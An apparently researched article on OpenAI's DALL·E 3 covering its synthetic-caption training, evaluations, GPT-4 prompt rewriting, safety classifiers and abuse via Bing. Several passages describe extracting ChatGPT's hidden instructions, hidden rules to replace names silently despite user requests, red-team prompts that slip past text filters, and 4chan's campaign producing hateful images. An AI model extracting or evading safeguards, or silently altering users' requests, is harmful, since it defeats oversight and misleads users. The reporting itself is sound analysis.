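# DALL·E 3: how OpenAI's 2023 image model was trained, safeguarded, misused and retired

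## Training on machine-written captions, 2022 to September 2023

DALL·E 3 was a model from OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, that generated images from text descriptions. OpenAI announced it on 20 September 2023, as SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI debuts new DALL-E 3 AI image generator* (2023) reported the same day, and withdrew it in 2026. OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 system card* (2023) presents it as a successor to DALL·E 2 with better "caption fidelity and image quality". Its main selling point was caption fidelity, which is how faithfully an image matches the text description. Researchers call this prompt following. Image generators of the time had "a tendency to ignore words or descriptions", according to OpenAI's announcement page, *DALL·E 3*. OpenAI's published account of the improvement is mostly about captions. Its researchers used a second model to write new captions for the training images and trained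 DALL·E 3 almost entirely on those.

### How DALL·E 2 worked and where it failed

DALL·E 2 and DALL·E 3 were both diffusion models. *Diffusion Models in Medical Image Inpainting* (2026) describes the standard method. In training, a program adds random noise to a real image step by step until only noise remains, and a neural network learns to predict that noise so the program can remove it. To make a new image, the program starts from pure noise and repeatedly removes the noise the network predicts. Developers make the model respond to text by training it on images paired with captions, from which the network learns which words go with which pictures. If no caption ever mentions the sink in a kitchen, the network has little chance to connect the word "sink" with the object.

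DALL·E 2 also relied on CLIP, an earlier OpenAI model that relates text to pictures. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained it on 400 million image-text pairs from the internet. CLIP turns each image and each text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and all the lists have the same length. For a batch of N pairs, training raises the cosine similarity (how closely two embeddings point in the same direction) of the N true pairings and lowers it for the N² − N false ones. As a result, a photograph of a dog and the words "a photo of a dog" have similar embeddings.

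*Hierarchical Text-Conditional Image Generation with CLIP Latents* (Ramesh, Dhariwal and colleagues, 2022) describes how DALL·E 2 worked. One network predicted a CLIP image embedding from the caption, and a diffusion model turned the embedding into a picture. The pictures were good, but when asked for a red cube on top of a blue cube, the system often mixed up the colours. GLIDE, an older OpenAI model that did not generate pictures from a CLIP image embedding, did better. Ramesh and colleagues suspected that the embedding does not record which property belongs to which object. Text on signs also came out garbled, partly because the network received captions as multi-letter chunks (tokens), which obscure the spelling.

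Rassin, Ravfogel and Goldberg (2022), in *DALLE-2 is Seeing Double*, tested for such errors by generating 12 images for each prompt. "A bat is flying over a baseball stadium" produced both the animal and a wooden bat in 11 of 12 images. "A fish and a gold ingot" produced a golden fish every time, but never did so without the word "gold". Across 17 prompts built around an ambiguous word, 80.3% of the images contained both meanings. The prompts were chosen to bring out the error, so ordinary users would have seen it far less often. Stable Diffusion, a rival model with public weights, seemed to make the error less often, which Rassin and colleagues attributed to its frequent failure to follow the prompt at all. They also found that the error mostly went away when the prompt was explicit, as with "a fruit bat", which produced only the mammal.

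### Writing new captions

Ramesh and colleagues had blamed the CLIP embedding. Betker, Goh and colleagues blamed the training captions in *Improving Image Generation with Better Captions*, the technical paper on DALL·E 3. People who caption a picture tend to name only its subject. They leave out other objects, such as a stop sign on the pavement, along with the position, number, colour and size of objects and any writing in the picture. Many web captions are also wrong, because developers take them from alt text, the text that a web page attaches to an image, which often contains an advertisement or a joke.

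Other researchers found the same problem. Radford and colleagues examined a collection of 100 million photographs, where many "titles" were file names generated by the camera. When they kept only the photographs with a natural English title or description, 15 million remained. *Getting it Right* (2024) counted phrases for 11 spatial relations in image captions. It found about 6 per 100 images in LAION, a large web-scraped collection, and about 21 per 100 in COCO, a smaller set captioned by hired annotators.

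Betker and colleagues' captioner is a language model with a picture attached. An ordinary language model learns to predict each token of a text from the ones before it. To make it describe an image, they also gave it information about the image, and since raw pixels are far too many, they used the CLIP image embedding. Training maximises

$$L(t,i)=\sum_j \log P(t_j \mid t_{j-k},\ldots,t_{j-1};\, z_j;\, F(i);\, \Theta)$$

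where t_j is the j-th token of the caption, k is how many earlier tokens the model receives, F(i) is the CLIP embedding of image i and Θ stands for the captioner's parameters. (The paper never defines z_j.) The captioner scores well when it gives a high probability to the token that actually comes next, given the caption so far and the embedding.

OpenAI first trained its image captioner on its existing image-text pairs, jointly with a CLIP objective. The captioner wrote decent captions but left out the same details as the human captions it had learned from. OpenAI then made two fine-tuned versions by training this base captioner further on small, specially made datasets. One was trained on captions that describe only the main subject, and it writes "short synthetic captions". The other was trained on long captions that also cover the surroundings, background, visible text, style and colours,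 and it writes "descriptive synthetic captions". "Improving Image Generation with Better Captions" does not give the size of either dataset or identify who wrote it. OpenAI then ran both versions over every image in the text-to-image training set.

"Improving Image Generation with Better Captions" includes the example of a photograph of a bathtub. Its alt text is an advertisement that reads "now at", followed by the web address of a plumbing retailer. The short synthetic caption reads "a white modern bathtub sits on a wooden floor". The descriptive caption runs to about 75 words and mentions a freestanding white tub, a wooden accent wall with glass-like panels, three pendant lights above the tub, a large window and a potted plant. An image model could learn nothing about bathtubs from the alt text, but it could learn about both bathtubs and pendant lights from the long caption. The long caption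 also has the tone of an estate agent's listing, which an image model will learn along with the facts. It calls the bathroom "luxurious" and the ambiance "serene and relaxing", and says the lights add "a touch of sophistication".

### The controlled experiments

To measure the effect of the captions alone, Betker and colleagues trained identical image models on the same images and varied only the text. Each was a diffusion model working on compressed 256-pixel images, and each received its text through T5, a language model that here only converts the caption into numbers. Training ran for 500,000 steps at a batch size of 2,048, or about a billion images in all. Every model then generated 50,000 images from captions in an evaluation set, and the researchers computed the CLIP score

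$$C(z_i,z_t)=\frac{z_i\cdot z_t}{\lVert z_i\rVert\,\lVert z_t\rVert}$$

with z_i the CLIP embedding of the generated image and z_t that of the caption. They averaged this over all 50,000 images and multiplied by 100.

The first experiment compared a model trained only on the original captions with one trained on 95% short synthetic captions and one trained on 95% descriptive synthetic captions. Both synthetic-caption models scored slightly higher than the first model against original captions, on a plot whose axis runs only from 25.8 to 27.2. They scored markedly higher against descriptive captions, on an axis from 31.0 to 33.5. Betker and colleagues conclude that training on synthetic captions has no downside.

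The small lead is more persuasive than the large one, because those models had trained almost entirely on machine-written text and still beat the baseline on the kind of caption the baseline had trained on. The large lead is partly due to the test, since the same captioner wrote both the training and test captions. Scores for long captions may also be less reliable, because CLIP's text encoder accepts at most 76 tokens and a caption as long as the bathtub's probably loses its end before scoring.

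The CLIP score is a weak measure for this purpose. *CLIPScore* (2021) proposed it for grading image captions, and Betker and colleagues chose it for its strong correlation with text-image similarity. But in *When are Lemons Purple?* (2022), the sentences "A man is walking into the room" and "A room is walking into the man" got nearly the same score for the same picture. *GenAI-Bench* (2024) used the score to pick the best of nine DALL·E 3 images for each prompt. Those images had an average human rating of 4.01, compared with 4.03 for images picked at random and 4.61 for images picked by human ratings. An average over 50,000 images can reveal a difference that disappears among nine images for one prompt, so the curves are good evidence that more of the right things appear in the picture, but they are almost no use for judging whether the red cube sits on the blue one or under it.

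In another experiment, the researchers varied the share of synthetic captions, testing 65%, 80%, 90% and 95%. For each training image, the software picked the descriptive synthetic caption with that probability and the original caption otherwise. The researchers dropped the 65% run midway because it was far behind on every evaluation. Among the other three, a higher share of synthetic captions always gave a higher score. These scores were between about 29.1 and 29.8, whereas a 95% descriptive blend had scored no more than about 27 in the earlier comparison, even though the researchers used original captions to calculate the scores both times. The paper does not explain the difference, so only curves within the same plot can be safely compared.

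Although the score kept rising as the share of synthetic captions grew, Betker and colleagues kept 5% human captions because they worried that the captioner had habits nobody would notice. Diffusion models pick up regularities in their training text. If every caption began with a space, they write, the model would work badly on prompts that did not. A captioner might always end with a full stop, start with "a", or write at the same length, and human captions bring the mix closer to the way people type. The reasoning is sensible, but they did not train a model on 100% synthetic captions, so they did not test whether the last 5% helps. Nguyen, Gadre and colleagues offer some independent support in *Improving multimodal datasets with image captioning*. They trained CLIP models, not image generators, and found that synthetic captions were individually less noisy but less varied as a set. Mixing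 them with web captions worked best.

### DALL·E 3 against its rivals

The finished DALL·E 3 was trained on 95% synthetic and 5% original captions. Betker and colleagues compared it with DALL·E 2 and with Stable Diffusion XL, a newer version of the public model. Much of the comparison used DrawBench, a set of about 200 deliberately awkward prompts in 11 categories. *Photorealistic Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Deep Language Understanding* (2022) introduced DrawBench along with Google's Imagen model. Each model made four images per prompt, and GPT-V, a version of OpenAI's GPT-4 language model that accepts images, judged each image correct or incorrect. The researchers ran the test twice, first with the prompts as written and then with longer versions written by GPT-4. GPT-V judged the images against the original prompts both times.

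| Test | DALL·E 3 | DALL·E 2 | Stable Diffusion XL |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP score on COCO captions | 32.0 | 31.4 | 30.5 |
| DrawBench, short prompts | 70.4% | 49.0% | 46.9% |
| DrawBench, expanded prompts | 81.0% | 52.4% | 51.1% |
| Right colour on the right object | 81.1% | 59.2% | 61.9% |
| Right shape | 67.5% | 54.7% | 61.9% |
| Right texture | 80.7% | 63.7% | 55.2% |

The last three rows come from T2I-CompBench, which uses a question-answering model to check the images. Expanding the prompts raised DALL·E 3's DrawBench result by 10.6 points, compared with 3.4 for DALL·E 2 and 4.2 for Stable Diffusion XL. One would expect a model trained on long captions to gain more. DALL·E 3 and DALL·E 2 differ by 0.6 in CLIP score, but by more than 20 points when GPT-V judges the images.

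Human raters also compared the images side by side and picked one from each pair, this time with Midjourney 5.2, a popular commercial generator, among the competitors. To test prompt following and style, the researchers wrote 170 captions like those users of a commercial product might enter. To test coherence, meaning whether the objects shown could exist, they took 250 captions from COCO. They collected three answers per image pair and report 2,040 ratings per model and question, which for 170 captions works out to four pairs per caption. They converted the choices into Elo scores, the rating system used in chess. On prompt following, DALL·E 3 scored 153.3, Midjourney −104.8 and Stable Diffusion XL −189.5. On the usual Elo scale, that means raters would choose DALL·E 3 over Midjourney about 82% of the time. DALL·E 3 led Midjourney only narrowly on style (74.0 to 30.9) and coherence (71.0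 to 48.9), which means raters would choose it roughly 56% and 53% of the time.

### How much of this came from the captions?

Those comparisons don't show how much the captions contributed. Betker and colleagues caution in a footnote that the results should not be treated as the effect of "simply training on synthetic captions", because DALL·E 3 had many other improvements over DALL·E 2. They do not describe these improvements, and they lacked the time and computing power to test them separately. DALL·E 3 was a larger version of the experimental models, with a new component for fine detail such as faces and lettering. It also received its text through the T5 encoder, whereas DALL·E 2 had relied on a CLIP image embedding. Ramesh and colleagues had already found that GLIDE, which did not use that embedding, was better than DALL·E 2 at giving two cubes the right colours. Some of the rise in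 the colour score from 59.2% to 81.1% may therefore come from dropping the embedding.

The measurements have problems of their own. GPT-V is an OpenAI product grading an OpenAI product, and on some kinds of prompt, counting in particular, Betker and colleagues found it no better than chance. Random grades on counting would blur the differences between models, though, and would not favour DALL·E 3. They put DrawBench to human raters as well, partly for this reason, and DALL·E 3 won again, with 61.7 against −34.0 for Stable Diffusion XL and −79.3 for DALL·E 2. (The raters put Stable Diffusion XL above DALL·E 2, the reverse of GPT-V's order.)

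The 170-caption test is probably less reliable. The models drew from full expanded captions, and raters judged the images against those same captions. DALL·E 3 had trained on text like this, and there is no reason to think that Midjourney had. DALL·E 3 led Stable Diffusion XL by 343 Elo points on these captions, which OpenAI wrote, but by 96 on DrawBench, an outside benchmark. The two leads are not exactly comparable because the tests included different sets of models, but 82% is probably too high an estimate of how often an ordinary user with an ordinary prompt would have preferred DALL·E 3 to Midjourney.

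The claim that DALL·E 3 followed prompts better than its rivals is still fairly secure, because outsiders found the same. In *Evaluating Text-to-Visual Generation with Image-to-Text Generation* (2024), people rated images from six models, including the newer Midjourney v6, on a separate benchmark. The raters preferred DALL·E 3 in nearly every skill except negation (prompts that ask for something to be absent).

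The best evidence that machine-written captions contributed to DALL·E 3's lead comes from the controlled experiments and similar ones by other groups. *A Picture is Worth a Thousand Words* (2023), which appeared a few weeks after the DALL·E 3 announcement, reports that fine-tuning an existing image model on machine-written captions improved it across the board. *On the Scalability of Diffusion-based Text-to-Image Generation* (2024) describes training the Stable Diffusion 2 design for 250,000 steps on alt text alone, and again with machine-written captions replacing the alt text half the time. The machine-written captions clearly raised the score on ImageReward, a measure other than the CLIP score. The evidence that such captions help is good, but how much of DALL·E 3's lead they explain is unknown.

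### Faults passed down from the captioner

Betker and colleagues list three weaknesses and trace each to a component. DALL·E 3 did not reliably follow phrases such as "to the left of" and "behind", which they attribute to the captioner being unreliable at stating where objects are. This is plausible but hard to separate from other explanations, since web captions also rarely mention position and DALL·E 2 had the same trouble. Better captions can at least supply the missing spatial phrases. In *Getting it Right*, the new captions for COCO images contained about three each.

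The researchers took care to have the captioner copy out prominent words in a picture, and as a result DALL·E 3 could produce lettering, though often with missing or extra letters. They suspect that the T5 text encoder causes these errors. Its tokens stand for whole words, so the image model has to learn the letters of each word from pictures. Ramesh and colleagues had described much the same difficulty in DALL·E 2, so the new captions did not remove it.

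The clearest flaw DALL·E 3 inherited from its captioner was its trouble with species names. Given a botanical drawing, the captioner would often make up a genus and species, even when the correct name was printed on the page. With birds it invented a species or gave none. DALL·E 3 in turn was unreliable when a prompt asked for a particular plant, such as *Arum dioscoridis*. *Precision or Recall?* (2024) suggests that such errors do more harm than omissions. In its experiments, how well the trained model matched images to text depended more on the accuracy of the captions than on their completeness. The 75-word bathtub caption gains completeness at the risk of accuracy, because each added detail could be wrong.

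### What later models kept

Synthetic captions became normal practice. *MIRO* (2025) calls them the "go-to method" for improving the match between text and image, and *i1* (2026) reports that most text-to-image models since DALL·E 3 have used them. DALL·E 3's recipe of 95% long descriptions did not become standard. *MIRO* trains on half synthetic and half real captions. *GPIC* (2026), a public image collection for training, has only synthetic captions, of which 9% are long, 45% medium, 45% short and 1% keyword lists.

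To measure the effect of caption length, Zeng and colleagues trained models on different mixes of long and short synthetic captions and tested them on GenEval, a benchmark of short prompts about objects. The model trained only on long captions scored 0.17 on the prompts as written and 0.73 after a language model had expanded them. The model trained only on short captions scored 0.47 and 0.60. Long captions are therefore better if something expands the user's prompt first, as GPT-4 did for DALL·E 3, and much worse otherwise. A mix with 60% long captions also scored 0.73 on the expanded prompts and 0.37 on the originals, so using only long captions had no advantage on this test. Zeng and colleagues still used only long captions for their final model. The choice of captioner also made a substantial difference.

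Some developers have also returned to using the web captions that OpenAI mostly discarded. *Nucleus-Image* (2026) uses CLIP to score how well each caption matches its image, keeps the good matches, has a model improve the middling ones and replaces the rest. When an image has both synthetic and original captions, *MOSS-Image Technical Report* (October 2026) uses synthetic ones 80% of the time, split equally between short, medium and long, and the original text 20% of the time. Its captioner receives the original caption along with the image, so the new description may keep details such as a plant's correct name.

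## Prompt rewriting and safeguards at launch, October 2023

Microsoft released DALL·E 3 to the general public before OpenAI did. Bing's enterprise customers got it first and users of Image Creator next, according to Tech Wire Asia's *DALL-E 3 AI image generator now available for everyone inside Bing*. Everyone else could use it for free from 3 October 2023, when SiliconANGLE published *Microsoft integrates OpenAI's DALL-E 3 into Bing for enhanced image creation* (2023). ChatGPT's paying Plus and Enterprise users got it on 19 October, as SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI integrates its latest image generator DALL-E 3 into ChatGPT app* (2023) reported that day. On 6 November OpenAI opened the model to developers through its API, with prices starting at $0.04 an image, according to its announcement *New models and developer products announced at DevDay* (2023).

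The safeguards depended on how people accessed the model. Microsoft ran its own moderation system, and its announcement, *DALL-E 3 now available in Bing Chat and Bing.com/create, for free!*, does little more than list nudity, violence, hate speech and illegal activities as content the system should block. OpenAI published much more in its system card, dated 3 October, but the examples there come from ChatGPT, and OpenAI warned that the API could give different results.

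### From request to picture

In *Now add a walrus* (2023), the programmer Simon Willison describes the result of typing "A super posh pelican with a monocle watching the Monaco F1" into ChatGPT in October 2023. According to OpenAI, a request like this went through several checks. ChatGPT could refuse it, as it already refused many requests on sensitive topics. Text classifiers, including OpenAI's existing Moderation API, screened the messages between ChatGPT and the user for policy violations. Blocklists caught particular words, which OpenAI had gathered from DALL·E 2, early users and its own search for risks.

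ChatGPT then rewrote the pelican request as four prompts, for a photo, an illustration, a watercolour and a vector image, and added yachts or a glittering sea to each. DALL·E 3 drew one picture per prompt. Output classifiers checked each picture and could block it before the user saw it.

OpenAI had also filtered the training images, removing the most explicit sexual and violent ones and some hate symbols. It used looser broad filters than it had for DALL·E 2 and added narrower ones for the worst categories. Filters for sexual content disproportionately remove images of women, so a model trained on strictly filtered images draws fewer women. Loosening the filter reduced that bias and enlarged the training set, but presumably left more for the later checks to catch.

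OpenAI's red teamers showed why DALL·E 3 needed several checks. They found that innocent words could produce a forbidden picture, which a filter that reads only the text would miss. They also obtained realistic images of events that never happened, including political ones, and of famous people the prompt did not name. Official documents were less of a problem because DALL·E 3 was not very good at producing them and other software was better. The red teamers also asked for diagrams relating to chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, but rated the risk as minimal, partly because the pictures were scientifically wrong.

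### Rewriting for detail

DALL·E 3 drew better from long prompts because it had been trained on long captions, so Betker and colleagues used GPT-4 to "upsample" short prompts into descriptions of 15 to 80 words. One sample rewrite turns "a man holding a sword" into a pale figure with long white hair in a dark forest, holding up a sword with a glowing blue blade. GPT-4 also corrected errors, rewriting a badly misspelled DrawBench prompt about a vessel as a description of a boat with oars, sails or an engine on a serene lake. Upsampling the prompts raised DALL·E 3's DrawBench score.

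According to OpenAI's *What's new with DALL·E 3?* (2023), GPT-4 rewrote every prompt sent to the API, and developers could not switch this off. The request "An infinite, uniform grid of tessellated cubes" grew to more than 50 words about isometric perspective and consistent light. OpenAI suggested that developers who wanted a closer match put instructions to the rewriter in the prompt, but this did not always work. In a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, *API Image Generation in Dall-E-3 changes my original prompt without my permission*, one user who wanted a simpler picture added a sentence asking for no revision, but it had no effect.

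### What rewriting did to users' results

In *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems*, Jahani, Manning and colleagues (2024) tested whether the rewriting helped people who knew exactly what they wanted. In December 2023 they recruited participants online and asked each to reproduce one of 15 images from business, graphic design and architecture. Participants had 25 minutes to submit at least 10 prompts. They earned $4, plus $8 if their best image was among the closest 20% to the target. The analysis covers 1,893 people.

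Each person unknowingly worked with one of three systems: DALL·E 2, DALL·E 3 with its usual prompt rewriting, or DALL·E 3 with a hidden instruction for GPT-4 to leave the prompt unchanged. Jahani and colleagues generated ten images from each prompt and computed the average cosine similarity between their CLIP embeddings and that of the target image.

With a hidden instruction not to rewrite prompts, DALL·E 3 beat DALL·E 2 by 0.0164, or about 0.19 standard deviations. With the usual rewriting, the lead was only 0.0069. Rewriting reduced users' gain from the better model by 58% (95% confidence interval 40% to 76%). The researchers read the rewritten prompts and found that GPT-4 had often added irrelevant details or slightly changed the meaning. The true loss may be larger, because GPT-4 sometimes rewrote prompts despite the hidden instruction.

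This result seems to contradict the DrawBench one because the two tests treat additions differently. Betker and colleagues instructed GPT-V to ignore any object that the prompt did not mention, so GPT-4 could add a sunset behind the boat without worsening the score. In the copying task, a sunset that is not in the target worsens the score. DrawBench prompts are also mostly short, while people in the experiment had reason to describe the target in detail. Rewriting therefore probably helped users with a vague idea of the image they wanted and hindered those with a precise one.

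Jahani and colleagues also looked at how people adapted. When they ran the prompts written for DALL·E 2 through DALL·E 3, they got about half of the improvement. The other half came from people writing differently for the better model, with prompts that were 24% longer on average. Hidden rewriting may interfere with this learning, since users cannot tell which words produced which part of the picture. ChatGPT's users, unlike the study's participants, could click on an image to read the prompt behind it, as Willison did.

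### Rewriting as policy

GPT-4 already rewrote users' requests, and OpenAI also used this step to enforce rules. Microsoft's *Prompt transformation*, the documentation for DALL·E 3 on its cloud service, lists both quality and safety as purposes of the rewriting. According to OpenAI, ChatGPT removed the names of public figures, described branded objects generically and gave people specific attributes. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user requests an image of Kim Jong-un on a beach in Hawaii, wearing a floral shirt and playing the ukulele. The rewritten prompt replaces his name with "a political leader" but keeps the beach, the shirt and the ukulele.

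Willison quotes the instructions behind such changes. Another user had got ChatGPT to reveal them, and Willison then extracted them himself. They told ChatGPT to replace names "silently", even if the user had asked for no changes and even if the name was misspelled ("Barake Obema"). A name could stay only if it was to appear as writing in the picture. For people in general, ChatGPT was to state the descent and gender of each person, and not to give everyone in an occupation the same gender or race. (Artists' styles had a rule of their own.)

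The instructions on descent and gender addressed a bias OpenAI had found in its trial with early users, where the people in DALL·E 3-early's images were mostly white, young and female. OpenAI calls specifying a person's appearance in the prompt "grounding". Without it, the model defaults to what was common in its training data. When asked for a portrait of a veterinarian, the tuned system wrote more varied people into its prompts, and the pictures became more varied too.

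Grounding had side effects. In two prompts that differed only in a guitarist's descent, the apparent ethnicity of the woman playing violin beside him also changed, although neither prompt mentioned hers. Adding "Japanese" to a description of an old man reading a newspaper in a park also changed the park. GPT-4 sometimes grounded prompts that needed no people. When asked for tiny potato kings in a potato kingdom, it added a middle-aged Filipino man and a young white woman with freckles standing among the potato citizens.

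### Measuring the bias correction

OpenAI compared six ways of rewriting prompts. It either left ChatGPT's instructions as they were or tuned them for diversity, and in some cases had a second language model rewrite the result. It scored each method by combining accuracy on several sub-tasks that represent the behaviour it wanted.

| Second rewriting model | Untuned instructions | Tuned instructions |
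|---|---|---|
| None | 60.8 | 64.0 |
| GPT-4 | 71.6 | 75.3 |
| Fine-tuned GPT-3.5 | 71.1 | 77.1 |

OpenAI released the version that scored 64.0. It left out the second model, a fine-tuned GPT-3.5, because of latency, performance and user experience. Another model call would have made every image slower. Tuning the instructions gained 3.2 points and adding the second model would have gained another 13.1, so the released version had about a fifth of the improvement OpenAI knew how to make.

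OpenAI notes that the scores only have meaning relative to each other. A score of 64.0 does not mean that 64% of images were free of bias. The test checked whether ChatGPT added gender and race to the rewritten prompts where it should, and how it distributed them. It checked only the prompts, so it cannot detect an image that departs from its prompt. OpenAI does not give the number of test prompts or the weight of each sub-task.

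There is some independent evidence that the technique works, though its effect depends heavily on which model rewrites the prompts. *Using LLMs as prompt modifier to avoid biases in AI image generators* (2025) tested it on a version of Stable Diffusion with 14 prompts about jobs and four images for each. With the original prompts, 12 of the 14 sets showed only men or only women. After ChatGPT rewrote the prompts, one set lacked the under-represented gender, and after Anthropic's Claude rewrote them, none did. With Llama, an open-weight model from Meta, seven still did.

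Outside tests of DALL·E 3 found gender bias in opposite directions. *A Unified Framework and Dataset for Assessing Societal Bias in Vision-Language Models* (2024) used neutral prompts about "a human" and an automatic classifier, which counted 751 men and 123 women in DALL·E 3's images and could not classify 142. DALL·E 3 was still the least biased of the three models tested; Stable Diffusion XL produced 1,001 men and 12 women. Hammad and Sowah (2025), in *Evaluating and comparing gender bias across four text-to-image models*, found the opposite with prompts about occupations. They generated 50 images for each of 30 professions through the API, and women outnumbered men in 28 of them. Women made up 78% of the chief executives and 82% of the surgeons. The API had rewritten the prompt "A Doctor" as a paragraph about a South Asian woman with her hair in a bun.

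The prompts may explain part of the difference. The instructions that Willison published name occupations as a case where ChatGPT must specify gender and race, and "a human" is not an occupation. OpenAI may also have changed the instructions between the two studies. The API produced one image per request, so the rewriting model picked a gender each time without access to its earlier choices. If it favoured women as a correction, later requests would not have offset the resulting surplus of women. ChatGPT wrote four prompts together, so it could vary gender within the set.

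### The classifier for sexual imagery

OpenAI built an output classifier for what it calls "racy" images, meaning nudity and sexual content. To do this, it left the CLIP encoder unchanged and trained a small additional model to turn an image's embedding into a score, with most of the work going into the training data.

OpenAI first labelled its training images by their prompts, counting an image as unsafe if the text moderation tool flagged its prompt. But an unsafe prompt can produce a harmless picture, so many labels were wrong. Checking every image by hand would have taken too long, so OpenAI ran the images through a Microsoft service that scores how likely an image is to be racy. The service's yes-or-no classification was unreliable, so staff inspected 1,024 images by hand to find a better cut-off score, then used it to relabel the whole set.

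The classifier tended to miss pictures that were harmless apart from one small area. To train it on such pictures, OpenAI pasted racy images into harmless ones, covering 20% of the picture. A classifier trained on those alone could have learned to detect pasted rectangles regardless of their content, so OpenAI also made copies with a harmless image pasted into the same place and labelled them safe. The last improvement was for wide and tall pictures. The classifier had previously scored only the central square, but now it scored three overlapping squares and used the highest score.

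OpenAI tested each version on images from the early-user trial and on 64 hard images, many of them offensive only in a small area. It measured false alarms on another test set.

| Classifier | Caught, early-user trial | Caught, 64 hard images | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| First version | 73.5% | 1.6% | 22.3% |
| Adjusted training settings | 83.0% | 10.9% | 16.9% |
| Relabelled images | 89.8% | 37.5% | 9.6% |
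| More relabelled images | 92.5% | 48.4% | 10.6% |
| Pasted-in regions | 92.5% | 64.1% | 10.4% |
| Three crops | 93.9% | 78.1% | 10.4% |

The classifier went from catching one of the 64 images to catching 50. Relabelling brought the largest single gain, 17 images, and cut false alarms almost by half. With so few images, the 78.1% figure could easily be off by ten points, and it is more likely too high than too low because OpenAI measured every version on the same 64. Still, a jump from one to 50 is far too large to be chance. One harmless image in ten is a lot to block, but this rate is harder to interpret because OpenAI does not describe the test set, which may contain unusually difficult cases. Using three crops should also raise the rate, since each crop is another chance for a false alarm. The table shows no increase, possibly because the images in that set were square.

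The classifier was also used to replace suggestive images that users had not asked for. DALL·E 3-early sometimes produced such images, particularly of women, from innocent requests such as one for a person having a picnic. Blocking them would punish users who had done nothing wrong, so when the classifier flagged an image, the system sent the prompt back to DALL·E 3 and used the classifier to guide the new attempt. OpenAI based the method on an existing technique called classifier guidance. In its standard form, the program calculates at each noise-removal step which small change to the image would move the classifier's score in the desired direction, then adds a little of that change. The image still follows the prompt but moves away from what triggered the classifier.

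OpenAI reports that DALL·E 3-launch produced such images 0.7% of the time on a set of prompts chosen to provoke them. It gives no figure for DALL·E 3-early on the same prompts, so the size of the improvement is unknown.

### Public figures

In 2023, OpenAI's policy barred DALL·E 3 from depicting any public figures. In the early-user trial, more than 100,000 requests had produced about 3,500 images containing public figures. OpenAI responded by making ChatGPT refuse more requests, lengthening the blocklist and adding an output classifier to detect famous faces. It later relaxed the rule, and Willison, in *Introducing 4o Image Generation*, described the policy for the model's successor as "much more permissive".

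OpenAI then ran two tests of 500 prompts each. For one, GPT-4 wrote prompts that asked for public figures. A classifier found the images with faces, GPT-4 with image input identified the people, and human reviewers checked the labels. Public figures appeared in 2.5% of the images from DALL·E 3-early and in none from DALL·E 3-launch. The early version was tested with its safeguards on, so the rewriting had probably removed most of the names. That would explain why its rate was so low when every prompt asked for a public figure and OpenAI describes the early model as able to draw them reliably.

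OpenAI took the other 500 prompts from the early-user trial, choosing ones that had seemed likely to produce public figures. ChatGPT refused 33.8% of them, and the image component, which includes the output classifier, refused 29.0%. About 0.7% produced images of a public figure, and the remaining 36.5% or so produced images without one.

Samples of this size can show that the launch version was better than the early one, but not that failures were rare enough. Finding no failures in 500 attempts is compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.6%, and finding three or four is compatible with anything from 0.2% to 2%. Such rates matter because ChatGPT receives so many requests. OpenAI estimates that in the month before the US election of November 2024, ChatGPT rejected over 250,000 requests for images of five politicians. If 0.6% of that many requests had got through, ChatGPT would have produced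 1,500 images.

The choice of prompts is a bigger problem than their number. Prompts that ask for a celebrity by name are the easiest to catch, because the blocklist and the rewriter both look for names. The trial prompts are more realistic, but OpenAI designed the new safeguards after studying that trial, so it was partly testing them on the cases it had built them for. Neither set includes prompts from people who kept trying after a refusal. The grading could also miss anyone GPT-4 did not recognise. OpenAI did not count how many refusals were mistakes. It says the trial prompts asked for public figures less explicitly than the synthetic ones, so some of the 62.8% that the system refused may have been legitimate requests.

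In *Evaluating Text-to-Image Platforms' Content Moderation During the 2024 US Presidential Election*, Greene, Norton and Shapiro (2025) turned 200 news headlines about eight American politicians into 400 prompts, two wordings per headline, and sent all of them to the DALL·E 3 API every week for 18 weeks. OpenAI blocked 17% of the 7,200 requests, but not very consistently. When it blocked one wording of a headline, it blocked the other only 25% of the time. About 82% of the prompts it blocked at least once got through in more than half of the weeks.

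The rewriting was much more reliable. Every prompt named a politician, but only 1% still did after GPT-4 had rewritten them. Tim Walz, the Democratic candidate for vice-president, became "a Caucasian male politician". Most of the names that remained were in prompts about J.D. Vance, whom GPT-4 had taken for "a man named Vance". Greene and colleagues conclude that the rewriting made the system of little use for political deepfakes in their study, although they measured only the blocking and the prompts and did not check whom the pictures resembled.

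## Abuse through Microsoft's image tools, October 2023 to 2024

OpenAI's published tests covered ChatGPT and OpenAI's API. Microsoft also ran DALL·E 3, with its own filters, in two free products, Bing Image Creator and the graphic design app Designer. In January 2024, an OpenAI spokesperson told GeekWire that the company had added a safeguard to its own products to refuse requests that name a public figure. OpenAI's test results are therefore a poor guide to what people could make with Microsoft's tools.

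### Hateful images from Bing, October 2023

Abuse began within days of the public release on 3 October. *Controversial creation* (Walia, 2023) describes pictures that the news site 404 Media made with Image Creator of SpongeBob SquarePants and Mickey Mouse flying planes towards what look like the Twin Towers. Microsoft then blocked prompts about the 11 September attacks. Meanwhile, users of 4chan, a loosely moderated message board, were organising a campaign to spread racist images. According to 404 Media's *4chan Uses Bing to Flood the Internet With Racist Images*, their guide gave instructions for generating pictures, adding captions that resembled political campaign material and posting the results on social media.

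*The Folly of DALL-E* (2023), by the investigative journalism group Bellingcat, reports photorealistic antisemitic caricatures, including images of Orthodox Jewish men carrying out the 9/11 attacks, and a poster for an invented Pixar film about the Holocaust. It also cites 254 posts on one 4chan board that had mentioned Image Creator's web address since 1 October. Media Matters' *4chan users are generating images* reports hundreds of shared links with over 100,000 combined replies. Many, but not all, of the replies contained what looked like an AI image, so the number of images is unknown.

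DALL·E 3 followed prompts well, which made the problem worse. Bellingcat gave the same prompts to Image Creator, Midjourney, Stable Diffusion and Leonardo AI. The other three usually failed to draw complicated scenes as described, whether or not the scenes were offensive. Image Creator drew them more accurately, but it also drew more explicit Nazi symbols. Midjourney was especially good at keeping such symbols out. The test used only a handful of prompts, chosen by journalists. None of the four generators refused a prompt about a Nazi commander, so Microsoft's was not the only one with gaps in its safeguards.

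Microsoft told Bellingcat that some people were using the tool "in ways that were not intended" and that it was adding guardrails. OpenAI replied that Microsoft was responsible for its own safeguards. By 12 October users were complaining that Image Creator refused inoffensive requests, according to PetaPixel's *Bing DALL-E 3 Users Left Frustrated Because of ‘Microsoft’s Censorship’* (2023).

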